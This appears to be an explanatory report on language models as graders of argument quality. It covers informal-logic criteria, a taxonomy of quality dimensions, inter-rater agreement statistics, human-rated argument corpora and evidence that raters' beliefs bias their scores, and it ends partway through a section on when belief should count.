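# Language models as graders of argument quality: how reliable they are and whose views they carry

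## What it means to grade an argument

Grading an argument means scoring how good it is, most often how well its reasons support its conclusion. Teachers do this with essays, judges with school debates, and referees with papers submitted to journals. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do it too. Given written criteria and a text, a model returns a score within seconds, and it can score millions of texts. A newspaper could use the scores to order the comments under an article, and a ministry could use them to sort replies to a public consultation. Whether either use would be wise depends first on what the scores measure, because "argument quality" covers several different things.

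### Premises, conclusions and the three tests

In logic, an argument is a claim, called the conclusion, together with the reasons someone offers for accepting it, called premises. In "His train is running late, so he will be late for dinner", the first clause is the premise and the second is the conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* adds a third part, the inference, which is the step from premises to conclusion. Writers often leave a part unstated. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) opens with this case against the death penalty: everyone, including murderers, has an inalienable right to life, and an execution violates that right. The text never states the conclusion, so the reader has to supply it.

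Formal logic judges an inference by its deductive validity. An argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. As a grade for public argument, validity is both too lenient and too strict. It passes arguments that nobody could use. The University of the West Indies' *Testing for Validity* describes someone who asserts that grass is green, asserts that it is not, and concludes that snails go best with garlic. This argument is valid because its premises contradict each other and so can never all be true.

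A test of validity also rejects arguments that sensible people accept. In *What Is Informal Logic?*, the philosopher J. Anthony Blair (2014) recalls that when he and others began teaching with newspaper arguments instead of invented ones in the 1970s, many of the arguments seemed good but were deductively invalid. Adding a missing premise could make them valid, but that premise was often plainly false. For example, the argument about the late diner becomes valid if we add "if his train is running late, he will be late for dinner." This only moves the weakness from the inference to a premise, because, as Blair points out in *Judging Arguments*, a premise like that is false on any evening when dinner is late too.

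Blair and Ralph Johnson proposed a different standard in their textbook *Logical Self-Defense* (1977). An argument is cogent, meaning logically good, if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to support it. These three tests became standard in informal logic, the study of reasoning in ordinary public discussion.

Premises are judged by their acceptability instead of their truth. The philosopher Charles Hamblin argued in 1970 that truth is neither enough nor required, because a true premise is no use if nobody knows it is true, while a reasonably probable one can serve perfectly well. Hamblin instead required that the audience actually accept the premise. That is awkward for a newspaper column, whose readers accept different things, so Blair and many others required that the premise be *worthy* of acceptance. Under Blair's more recent definition, people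 are entitled to accept a premise if they know it or believe it on good grounds, if it is common knowledge around them, or if it follows from things of that kind. Acceptability still depends on who the audience is, but a poll of the audience would not settle it, since people can refuse a premise they ought to accept or accept one they are not entitled to.

A premise is relevant if it counts for or against the conclusion. Blair treats relevance as a yes-or-no matter of whether the premise, if true, would on its own make the conclusion more plausible. How much more plausible is a question of sufficiency, which is whether the relevant premises together entitle the audience to accept the conclusion. What counts as enough varies with the claim. One example can prove that something is possible but is weak evidence of what is usual, while a well-drawn sample of 2,000 people can support a claim about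 350 million. Some theorists have objected that sufficiency makes relevance redundant, since irrelevant premises can never add up to enough. Blair concedes the point but keeps both tests because people do offer irrelevant reasons, and an assessor has to set those aside before weighing the rest.

After thirty years of criticism of the tests, Blair, one of their inventors, argues in *Relevance, Acceptability, and Sufficiency Today* that all three still have a place, "but in much-modified roles".

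### The taxonomy of 2017

Cogency is only one of the things people mean when they call an argument good. Wachsmuth and colleagues, a group of computational linguists, surveyed theories of argument from Aristotle onwards and identified three main dimensions of quality. *Cogency* is the logical quality just described. *Effectiveness* is rhetorical quality, or how well the argument persuades its audience. *Reasonableness* is dialectical quality, or how much the argument helps to resolve a disagreement. An argument can be cogent without being effective, or effective without being reasonable. The three dimensions have eleven sub-dimensions between them, and a score for overall quality brings the total to fifteen. The group also had three experts score 320 arguments on all fifteen, from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

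| Main dimension | Sub-dimension | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency | Local acceptability | The premises are rationally worthy of belief |
| | Local relevance | The premises count for or against the conclusion |
| | Local sufficiency | Together, the premises make it rational to draw the conclusion |
| Effectiveness | Credibility | The author comes across as worthy of belief |
| | Emotional appeal | The emotions it creates make the audience more open to the author's case |
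| | Clarity | The language is correct, unambiguous, no more complex than necessary, and on the issue |
| | Appropriateness | The wording is in proportion to the issue and supports credibility and emotion |
| | Arrangement | Issue, arguments and conclusion come in the right order |
| Reasonableness | Global acceptability | The audience accepts both the raising of these arguments and the way the author puts them |
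| | Global relevance | The text helps people to reach a final conclusion on the issue |
| | Global sufficiency | The text adequately rebuts the counterarguments that one could anticipate |

Effectiveness differs in kind from the other qualities in the table. An argument is effective if it persuades its target audience or confirms what the audience already thinks, whether or not the audience is right. A grader that scores effectiveness is therefore partly predicting how people will respond.

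The taxonomy has no formula for combining its dimensions into an overall grade. Wachsmuth and Werner (2020), in *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments*, describe overall quality as a subjective weighting of the other fourteen dimensions, so the grade depends a good deal on who does the weighting.

### One argument, scored

Suppose that a resident writes this to a local paper:

> The town should lower the speed limit on residential streets from 50 to 30 kilometres an hour. A crash at 30 is much less likely to kill a pedestrian than a crash at 50. The next town lowered its limit last year, and no pedestrian has died there since. Besides, the mayor who set our present limit later went to prison for fraud.

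The argument earns a 3 for local acceptability. It is common knowledge that faster cars do more harm, and the claims about the next town and the mayor are public record that residents know or could easily check. A reader from another country, with no source to consult, might fairly give it a 2.

The argument gets a 2 for local relevance because the physics of a crash and the experience of the next town bear on whether to lower the limit, but the mayor's fraud does not. If a premise is either relevant or not, as Blair holds, a middle score can only mean that the argument mixes relevant and irrelevant premises.

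Local sufficiency also gets a 2. Setting aside the premise about the mayor, the letter gives the council enough reason to discuss the proposal but not to adopt it. The premise about crashes shows a real benefit, provided that drivers obey the new signs. The next town's record adds little, because a small town can easily go a year without a pedestrian death whatever its speed limit. The letter also includes nothing about how often cars hit people on these streets.

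All three scores are local, meaning that they concern the argument's premises and how they bear on its conclusion. Global scores concern the discussion it is part of. If the council already agreed that slower traffic is safer but was divided over whether the buses could still keep to their timetable, the letter's local scores would stay the same. Its global relevance would fall to 1, because nothing in it helps to settle the question about buses. Its global sufficiency is 1 either way, because the writer doesn't answer the most predictable objection, that journeys would take longer.

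The line between local and global sufficiency is less clear than it looks in the table. Blair counts the successful refutation of objections as part of sufficiency. A rater who learned the test from him would take a point off local sufficiency because the argument doesn't address journey times, while the taxonomy counts that omission under global sufficiency. No text could answer every objection, as there may be infinitely many, so Wachsmuth and colleagues ask only for replies to the ones that an author could have anticipated.

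Two careful raters could differ over the 2 for local sufficiency. The letter's conclusion is about what to do, and how much support such a conclusion needs depends on what else the rater cares about. A rater who thinks little of a few extra minutes in the car will find the premise about crashes nearly enough by itself, and could reasonably give a 3. A rater who thinks those minutes are a serious loss when added up over every driver and every day will want much more evidence, and may well give a 1. The two could agree on every fact and differ only in how they weigh safety against time, but their scores would look like a disagreement about logic. In Blair's account, arguments about what to do often end this way, with people who accept the same values but weigh them differently, and sufficiency can then mean only that each side has made its best case.

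Real raters also disagree. The three experts scored a text that calls for a ban on plastic water bottles outside emergencies, arguing that the bottles pollute the land, contain only filtered tap water and earn big companies "1000% of the profit". All three gave it 3 for local relevance and 2 for local sufficiency. For acceptability, two gave it 3 and one gave it 2. Those scores seem generous, since the percentage cannot be literally true, but the experts presumably disregarded it. For effectiveness, they gave it 3, 2 and 1.

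Raters can also disagree about what the author meant, before they apply any of the tests. In a pilot study reported in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (Lauscher, Ng and colleagues, 2020), three annotators with training in linguistics scored a defence of government censorship that has several signs of irony, including an "um" and a remark about no longer needing firing squads. On a five-point scale, they gave it 1, 5 and 2 for effectiveness and 4, 4 and 2 for cogency.

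### Handing the job to a model

A model grader is a language model that someone has instructed or trained to score arguments by a rubric, which is the written set of criteria, scale and weights. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and that its developers have then trained further to follow instructions. The simplest way to use one as a grader is to give it the rubric and the argument and ask for a score, perhaps with reasons first. A developer can also train the model further on arguments that people have already scored, until its scores come close to theirs. Human choices therefore affect the scores through the rubric, the training and any labelled examples. The model produces a score that its training has made likely for that text, and it may not work through acceptability, relevance and sufficiency as a logician would.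 Most models also choose their output partly at random, so the same letter about speed limits can get a 2 on one run and a 3 on the next.

### Repeatability, agreement and validity

Variation between runs is a failure of repeatability, which is how far one grader gives the same item the same score on repeated runs. It is easy to detect by running the grader twice. Inter-rater agreement is how far different raters give the same item the same score. Validity is how far a score measures the quality it is named after, and neither repeatability nor agreement can establish it. For example, a program that reversed the scale would give a 1 to every argument that deserved a 3, and a 3 to every argument that deserved a 1. It would give those arguments the same wrong scores on every run, and a second copy of the program would agree with it perfectly.

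A grader that measures only length gives the same text the same score every time, and in one collection of arguments it also came fairly close to experts' scores without assessing any premises. Wachsmuth and Werner trained simple statistical models to predict those scores from different features of a text. For overall quality, a model that used only length (counts of words, sentences and the like, and the ratios between them) missed the experts' average score by 0.36 points. A model with all eight kinds of feature missed by 0.37, and guessing the mean every time missed by 0.45. Perhaps longer arguments in that collection really were better, since it takes some words to give reasons. Wachsmuth and Werner saw a bias in the collection and thought that it called the validity of the experts' own scores into question.

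Argument grading has no answer key, which makes validity harder to check. The content analyst Klaus Krippendorff distinguishes a coding process's accuracy, which is how well it matches a trusted standard, from its reproducibility across coders. For arguments, the trusted standard is nearly always other people's scores, usually those of experts. Most of the evidence on whether a model grader is right is therefore evidence that it agrees with somebody, so how researchers measure agreement matters a great deal.

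Counting matches will not do, because two raters who scored at random would match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, a measure for two raters, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept to their usual mix of scores but handed the scores out at random. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

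α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement between raters, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Both measures equal 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts, and fall below 0 when they disagree more than chance predicts. Alpha has the practical advantage of handling any number of raters and missing scores.

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, each rate ten items 0 or 1. If the items are arguments and 1 means "sufficient", Meg finds two of them sufficient and Owen finds four. They agree on six of the ten, with both calling one sufficient and five not sufficient.

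For kappa, pₒ is 0.60. Both would say "sufficient" by chance 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 of the time and "insufficient" 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 of the time, so pₑ is 0.56. Kappa is then (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or about 0.09.

For alpha, Dₒ is the share of arguments on which they differ, 0.40. Dₑ is the chance that two scores drawn without replacement from the pool of all twenty differ. The pool holds fourteen 0s and six 1s, so Dₑ is 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or about 0.442. Alpha is 1 − 0.40 / 0.442, or about 0.095.

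Meg and Owen agree on six arguments out of ten, which is barely above chance by both measures. This is because each of them says "insufficient" most of the time, so they would often agree even without reading the arguments.

On a scale with more than two points, alpha can also account for how far apart the scores are. If the analyst treats the scale as having equal steps, each disagreement counts by the square of the gap, so a 1 against a 3 counts four times as much as a 1 against a 2. For one small dataset with four observers, Krippendorff gets an alpha of 0.743 when all mismatches count equally, 0.815 when the scores are treated as ranks and 0.849 when they are treated as equal steps. Anyone comparing alphas from two studies should check that the analysts treated the scores the same way.

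Many studies of model graders instead report a rank correlation (Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau), which runs from 1 when two graders put the arguments in the same order to −1 when their orders are opposite. A rank correlation doesn't show whether one grader is consistently harsher than the other.

### Capture

A grader can do well on every one of these measures and still have a slant that nobody intended. Suppose that the people who label the training data all drive to work. They may well agree that letters in favour of lower speed limits fall short on sufficiency, which would give them a high alpha. A model trained on their labels would reproduce that judgement and score as accurate when tested against more labels from the same people.

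In this report, "capture" means that a grader's scores reproduce the views or interests of those who build, instruct or own it, whether by design or by accident. A biased person who marks thirty essays does limited harm, but a single model that scores the comments, consultations and speeches of a whole country could do more. Scoring at that scale raises two questions. Do model scores track cogency, relevance and sufficiency well enough that the scoring could improve public debate? And how far would it spread the views of whoever writes the rubric, labels the data or trains the model?

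## How human ratings of arguments are collected, and how far raters agree

Researchers train and test model graders on human ratings from a small number of corpora, or collections of rated texts. Some corpora use absolute rating, in which a person scores one argument at a time, while others use pairwise rating, in which a person reads two arguments and picks the better one.

### What each method asks of a rater

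A rater who gives an argument a 2 for sufficiency needs some idea of what a 1 and a 3 look like, and people's ideas differ. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, one rater's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across raters. Raters' rankings were somewhat closer when they chose between pairs. Their correlations with the group's ranking ranged from 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for absolute scores.

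*Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (Gienapp, Stein and colleagues, 2020) notes that raters rarely see the steps on a scale as equal, although researchers who average the scores treat them that way. Asking raters to choose the better of two arguments avoids this problem and takes little training. But the work grows quickly, because n arguments make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 arguments make 45 pairs and 100 make 4,950. The choice also doesn't show whether either argument is good.

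For *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), Gretz, Friedman and colleagues at IBM showed raters one argument at a time. Raters answered yes or no to whether they would recommend that a friend use it as it stands in a speech on the topic, regardless of their own opinion. Ten people rated each argument, and its score is the share who said yes, with more weight for raters who tend to agree with others. Raters don't have to use a scale, but each still has to decide how good is good enough. The method also needs far fewer answers than pairwise rating. The corpus has 30,497 arguments on 71 topics, so it took about 305,000 answers. Comparing every argument with every other on the same topic and side would take more than three million, even with one rater per pair.

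Individual scores and pairwise comparisons tend to agree when one argument is much better than the other. To check this, Gretz and colleagues gave pairs of arguments to seven new raters and dropped the pairs on which fewer than 70% of them agreed. When two arguments' scores were at least 0.75 apart on the scale from 0 to 1, the majority always preferred the higher-scoring one, but fewer than 1% of all pairs were that far apart. When the gap was 0.25 or less, the majority preferred the higher-scoring one 66% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Assaf Toledo and colleagues had found a similar pattern in a smaller IBM corpus, and in *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) they suggest saving the more expensive pairwise ratings for arguments with similar scores.

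Ratings also agree to some extent across corpora. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, compared crowd and expert judgements of 736 pairs of arguments. Crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks) had picked the more convincing argument in each pair, and experts had separately scored both arguments. The crowd's choices had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the experts' scores for overall quality, 0.59 for cogency and 0.38 for emotional appeal.

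### From comparisons to a ranking

Researchers need a way to turn thousands of separate choices into one score per argument. A common one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each argument i a positive number g_i, called its merit, and assumes that

P(i beats j) = g_i / (g_i + g_j)

An argument with three times the merit of another should therefore win three comparisons out of four. Fitting the model means finding the merits that make the observed choices most probable.

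Suppose a newspaper has three letters about the speed limit, A, B and C, and fifteen readers compare each pair. A beats B by 10 to 5, B beats C by 10 to 5, and A beats C by 12 to 3. Only the ratios between merits matter, so we can set C's merit at 1. B beat C twice as often as it lost, so B's merit is 2. A beat B by the same ratio, so A's merit is 4, and the ranking is A, B, C. The model then predicts that A beats C with probability 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, or 12 times in 15, as observed.

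Real choices rarely fit this exactly. If A had beaten C by only 10 to 5, no three merits could reproduce all three results. The best fit would then be the merits that make each letter's expected number of wins equal its actual number, which is 20 for A, 15 for B and 10 for C. Those merits are about 2.55, 1.60 and 1. The order stays the same, but A now has a 61% chance of beating B and a 72% chance of beating C, although it actually won 67% of its comparisons with each.

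The model assumes that all the arguments lie on a single scale from worst to best. If readers preferred letter A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 10 to 5, all three would get the same merit, and the scores would not show that readers had clear preferences. Merits are also relative. A merit of 4 puts letter A ahead of its two rivals, but three terrible letters could get the same merits as three excellent ones.

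An argument that wins all its comparisons is a problem too, because its merit can grow without limit. Gienapp and colleagues prevent this by adding an imaginary argument that beats every real argument once and loses to it once. They also allow for ties, by multiplying the opponent's merit by a number θ that is at least 1:

P(i beats j) = g_i / (g_i + θg_j)

If θ is 1.5, two equally good arguments each win 40% of the time and tie the remaining 20%.

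### The main corpora

| Corpus | Size | Source of texts | Raters | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg (2016) | 1,052 arguments in over 16,000 pairs | Debate website | Five crowd workers per pair | Which argument is more convincing? | No alpha reported |
| Dagstuhl-15512 (2017) | 320 posts | Chosen from UKPConvArg | Three experts | Score 15 qualities from 1 to 3 | Alpha 0.17 to 0.45, by quality |
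| IBM-Rank-30k (2019) | 30,497 arguments | Mostly crowd workers, writing to order | Ten crowd workers per argument | Would you recommend it for a friend's speech? | Average kappa 0.12 |
| GAQCorpus (2020) | 5,285 arguments | Question-and-answer forum, debate forums, restaurant reviews | Ten crowd workers, up to three linguists, or both | Score cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality from 1 to 5 | Alpha 0.11 to 0.53 between crowd and expert averages |
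| Webis-ArgQuality-20 (2020) | 1,271 arguments in 13,952 pairs | Debate websites | One crowd worker per pair | Which has the better logical structure? Which has the better style? Which is more useful in a debate? | None can be computed |

Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych built UKPConvArg, the dataset that most later work on pairwise rating of arguments builds on. Instead of an alpha, they reported that the best-ranked rater for each pair matched the final label 93.5% of the time. Gienapp and colleagues take this as a sign that crowd workers are accurate enough at pairwise rating. But that figure covers only the most reliable worker on each pair, and a typical worker would presumably do worse.

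In Webis-ArgQuality-20, each pair received one worker's judgement per question, so there is no agreement to report, as *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) points out. Gienapp and colleagues chose this design because of a test on the UKPConvArg comparisons, in which they discarded most of the comparisons and measured how well the rest recovered the full ranking. With one judgement per pair, 14% of all the judgements gave a ranking that correlated with the full one at 0.92, and 7% gave a correlation of 0.82. Spending money on more pairs worked better than spending it on more judgements of the same pair. This is good evidence that a few comparisons can be enough to recover a ranking, but it doesn't show that other workers would have produced the same ranking, because the full ranking came from the same people's choices.

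The wording of the questions also matters. Asking "Which text has the better logical structure?" is somewhat different from asking which is more cogent, since a text can be well structured and have false premises. However, the workers saw an example of a weak argument with a note that its evidence was insufficient, so some may have considered sufficiency when they answered.

In IBM's corpus, the average kappa between pairs of raters was only 0.12 on argument quality. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the average was 0.83 when the same raters marked, in the same task, whether each argument was for or against the topic. IBM had also removed anyone who failed more than a fifth of the hidden test questions.

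Even so, an average over many raters can be much steadier than any one of them. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard result in the theory of testing, gives the reliability of an average of k raters as

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between two single raters. If we take 0.12 as a rough value for r, an average of five raters should have a reliability of about 0.41. Gretz and colleagues split each argument's ten raters into two groups of five and found that the two sets of scores correlated at 0.42. For all ten raters the formula gives 0.58. The scores therefore contain real information, but ten different people would put many of the arguments in a different order.

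For GAQCorpus, Lauscher and colleagues took 2,085 answers from Yahoo! Answers, 2,100 posts from debate forums and 1,100 restaurant reviews, treating a review's star rating as the conclusion and its text as the premises. Crowd workers and linguists both scored 1,138 of these texts. On overall quality, the two groups' average scores agreed fairly well for the answers (alpha 0.53), less well for the reviews (0.33) and poorly for the debate posts (0.19). The alphas for cogency, in the same order, were 0.42, 0.32 and 0.14. Of the three kinds of text, debate posts are the closest to the public argument that people might want a model to grade.

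### Two ranges for the same three experts

Dagstuhl-15512 is the most important corpus for cogency, relevance and sufficiency because its experts scored each of them separately. It contains ten posts for each side of 16 issues, and half of these are the posts that UKPConvArg's crowd had ranked highest. Published figures for the experts' agreement differ. Gienapp and colleagues report alphas from 0.26 to 0.51, depending on the quality scored, as do Wachsmuth and Werner. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.17 to 0.45 for the same scores.

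The ranges differ because Wachsmuth and colleagues calculated alpha for only the two experts who agreed most, while Mirzakhmedova and colleagues calculated it for all three. A table caption in the original 2017 paper states that only two experts were used, but the later papers repeated the range without that detail. Including the third expert lowers alpha for local sufficiency from 0.44 to 0.27. Alpha for three raters is close to the average over the three possible pairs, so the other two pairs probably agreed at only about 0.2. The lower range is the better guide to how well one expert's score predicts another's.

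Choosing raters by how well they agree can raise alpha a lot. In a pilot for the same corpus, seven of its authors scored 20 comments, and alpha across all seven was at most 0.22 for any quality. When Wachsmuth and colleagues picked the three who agreed most on each quality, alpha rose to between 0.23 and 0.60. They then rewrote the guidelines and chose the three experts for the corpus based on their availability.

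The 2017 paper also reports that at least two of the three experts gave the same score in 87.5% to 98% of cases. These percentages are high partly because at least two of three people scoring at random on a three-point scale would match 78% of the time. All three experts gave the same score in only 17% to 45% of cases.

The experts' individual scores are public, which is unusual, so anyone can recalculate these figures. In *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 datasets of argument quality and found individual ratings for only 24. They describe agreement in the field as generally moderate.

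### Where raters agree least

The table below gives alphas from four calculations on the Dagstuhl arguments. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues recruited the students, who were undergraduates using simplified guidelines. The last column compares the experts' average score with the average score of crowd workers in a study by Wachsmuth and colleagues, where ten workers rated each argument.

| Quality | Two closest experts | All three experts | Three students | Crowd average and expert average |
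|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cogency | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Local acceptability | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Local relevance | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Local sufficiency | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Effectiveness | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Emotional appeal | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Appropriateness | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Reasonableness | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
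| Global sufficiency | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.27 | −0.17 |
| Overall quality | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The three experts agreed least on appropriateness and global sufficiency (0.17 each), followed by emotional appeal (0.21). They agreed more on local relevance (0.41). Agreement on local sufficiency was 0.27, which is a problem for anyone grading how well reasons support conclusions, because that mostly means judging sufficiency. Local sufficiency also had the strongest correlation with the experts' overall cogency scores, at 0.84.

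The last column isn't directly comparable with the others, because averaging removes much of the noise in individual scores. That may be why agreement on appropriateness is so high there and so low among the experts. Even with averaging, crowd and experts agreed at only 0.18 on local sufficiency, and on global sufficiency, which is about rebutting likely counterarguments, they disagreed more than chance would predict. Wachsmuth and colleagues also tried a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable workers, which raised agreement to 0.31 on local sufficiency and 0.19 on global sufficiency.

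They then split the ten workers into two groups of five. On local sufficiency, one group's average ratings agreed with the experts' at 0.34 and the other's at −0.04. Both groups rated the same arguments under the same instructions, so a researcher who had hired only five workers could have reported either figure.

Raters have agreed far more closely on other texts. In *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), two raters reached an alpha of 0.95 for both the content and the overall quality of school essays. Their lowest alpha was 0.77, for relevance.

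### Whether simpler instructions help

After the crowd study, Wachsmuth and colleagues called for a simpler task. Ng, Lauscher and colleagues (2020), in *Creating a Domain-diverse Corpus for Theory-based Argument Quality Assessment*, developed one for GAQCorpus through 14 pilots with four linguists. They cut the number of scores from fifteen to four and turned the eleven sub-dimensions into plain questions for raters to keep in mind. For local sufficiency, the question was "Do the justifications provide enough support to draw a conclusion?"

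Ten crowd workers, as before, rated each of 200 Dagstuhl arguments under the new design. Their agreement with the experts rose from 0.27 to 0.46 for cogency and from 0.43 to 0.55 for overall quality. It reached 0.48 for both effectiveness and reasonableness. The size of those two gains is unclear because the earlier figures are 0.13 for effectiveness and 0.33 for reasonableness in the crowd study, but 0.38 and 0.13 in the comparison by Ng and colleagues.

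Simplification probably helped, but the test can't show what raised agreement, because the number of scores, the wording and the workers all changed together. In the pilots, agreement was no worse on a five-point scale than on a three-point one, or when raters only read the guiding questions without answering them, which suggests that those changes made little difference. The improvement did not carry over to the new debate posts, where the same design gave an alpha of 0.14 for cogency. Ng and colleagues suggest that those posts were more complex.

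The students' guidelines used simpler wording but kept all fifteen scores. They replaced "premises" with "reasons" and spelled out the conclusion, so local acceptability became "The reasons are individually believable: they could be true." The students agreed with one another a little more than the experts did on local sufficiency (0.35 against 0.27) and a little less on local relevance (0.36 against 0.41). Over all fifteen qualities together, alpha was 0.37 for the students and 0.40 for the experts.

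The students' agreement figures are somewhat inflated. Of the 248 arguments with enough ratings to use, 163 had more than three, and for those Mirzakhmedova and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best. Nobody selected the experts' scores this way. Even after this selection, the students agreed poorly with the experts. Alpha was only 0.25 when the researchers pooled the two groups' scores.

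## Why raters disagree, and what that means for any grader

Two people can score the same argument differently because one was careless, or because they understand the criteria differently, know different things about the subject, or hold different values or beliefs about the conclusion. Agreement figures like those for the corpora above don't separate these causes. Each cause needs a different remedy, and a researcher who treats all disagreement as noise will discard useful information.

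### Carelessness, vague criteria and knowledge

Carelessness is the easiest cause of disagreement to detect, because researchers can plant questions with obvious answers. In *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024), 34 of the 187 people recruited online to rate political arguments failed such checks. A careless rater's scores are close to random, so they add noise to an average without favouring either side of an issue. Romberg and colleagues found three datasets where researchers instead dropped raters who disagreed with the others, a method that removes careful people with unusual views along with careless ones.

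Romberg and colleagues also disagreed over vague criteria while preparing their review. Three of them independently sorted ten papers by the kinds of argument quality that each paper's dataset covered. They agreed perfectly on whether a dataset covered logical cogency, but their average kappa across all 23 categories was only 0.52. One clear reason was that an error in reasoning can affect any of the main dimensions, and the three filed such errors in different places. They then refined their guidelines. A better rule can remove disagreement of this kind, but outsiders often can't check what rule the raters had. Guidelines were available for only 32 of the 103 datasets until Romberg and colleagues wrote to the creators, who released 14 more.

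Differences in knowledge affect acceptability and sufficiency most. A traffic engineer who knows how often drivers ignore new signs has reason to score the letter about speed limits lower than a resident who assumes that drivers will obey. The engineer is better informed, and averaging the engineer's score with those of nine residents would lose most of that information. Giving all ten the same facts should bring their scores closer together. If it doesn't, they probably differ in their values or in what they already believe about the conclusion.

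### Scoring the conclusion instead of the argument

People tend to rate an argument as stronger when they agree with its conclusion. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, surveyed 112 students at the University of Michigan and chose seven issues that split them about evenly, including the death penalty and hitting children. Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students rated 14 short arguments, one for each side of each issue, from 1 (very weak) to 7 (very strong). One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because it creates a chance of sentencing innocent people to death. Edwards and Smith defined strength for the students as how far the conclusion follows from the premise, and warned them that this was different from whether they agreed with the conclusion.

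On five of the seven issues, students with firm views still rated the argument against their own side about half as strong as the one for it. They also spent longer reading the opposing argument and later wrote down more objections to conclusions they rejected. Edwards and Smith argue that people accept an argument that fits their views more or less at face value, but search their memories for ways to undermine one that doesn't. The two issues that showed no effect, executing murderers under 16 and random alcohol checks on drivers, were among those the students said they knew least about.

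Edwards and Smith ran a second experiment to separate belief from knowledge. They tested what students knew about the death penalty, kept only students with middling scores, and had 85 of them rate one argument against the death penalty. Supporters of the death penalty still rated the argument much lower than opponents did. This rules out how much each side knew as the explanation, though the two sides may have known different things.

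Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found a similar effect with real arguments from campaign groups such as the National Rifle Association. In two studies, of 126 and 136 students, participants rated four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action. The researchers told them repeatedly to be objective and set their feelings aside. They subtracted each student's ratings of the "con" arguments from those of the "pro" arguments. Between the firmest opponent of a policy and its firmest supporter, this difference shifted by 33% to 47% of its full range, depending on the study and the issue.

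For the third of students who knew most about politics, the shift was 48% to 67%. For the third who knew least, it was statistically significant in only one of four comparisons. The estimates are rough because each group had only 17 to 24 students. Still, they suggest that hiring well-informed raters to fix the knowledge problem could make the belief problem worse. Hiring open-minded raters may not help much either. According to the review *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, the tendency to favour one's own side, unlike most other cognitive biases, barely correlates with scores for open-minded thinking.

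More recent experiments compare the effects of belief and argument quality on ratings. Participants first say how true they think eight political claims are, then rate a 75-word argument about each on a six-point scale. In the 2024 experiment by Deans-Browne and colleagues, with 152 participants who passed the checks, moving from one end of the belief scale to the other changed an argument's rating by 1.95 points, while replacing a good argument with a mere appeal to authority changed it by 1.45. In Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025), *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments*, with 112 participants, belief changed ratings by 1.2 points, and the difference between good arguments and self-contradictory ones was 0.68.

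These figures don't show that belief generally matters more than quality, because the belief figures compare people at opposite extremes and the quality figures depend on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments. Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann's *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality* (2025) provides more telling evidence. According to Hedrih's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (2025), some of the study's left-leaning and right-leaning arguments used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Left-leaning and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics.

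Deans-Browne is an author of all these recent studies, and also of Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, which found the same pattern among 840 British adults rating arguments about immigration. Still, the two older papers came from other groups and used other materials, so the effect itself seems solid. Its size varies with the setting. Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, summarise a 2013 experiment in which Americans' ratings of arguments followed their party's position only when the researchers presented the parties as polarised. (The language models that Pate and colleagues tested did not reproduce the human pattern.)

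### When belief should count

In formal logic, letting the conclusion affect the score is plainly an error. Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019) give this example: all things made of plants are healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy. The argument is valid, but many people judge it invalid, and more of them accept it when "salads" replaces "cigarettes".

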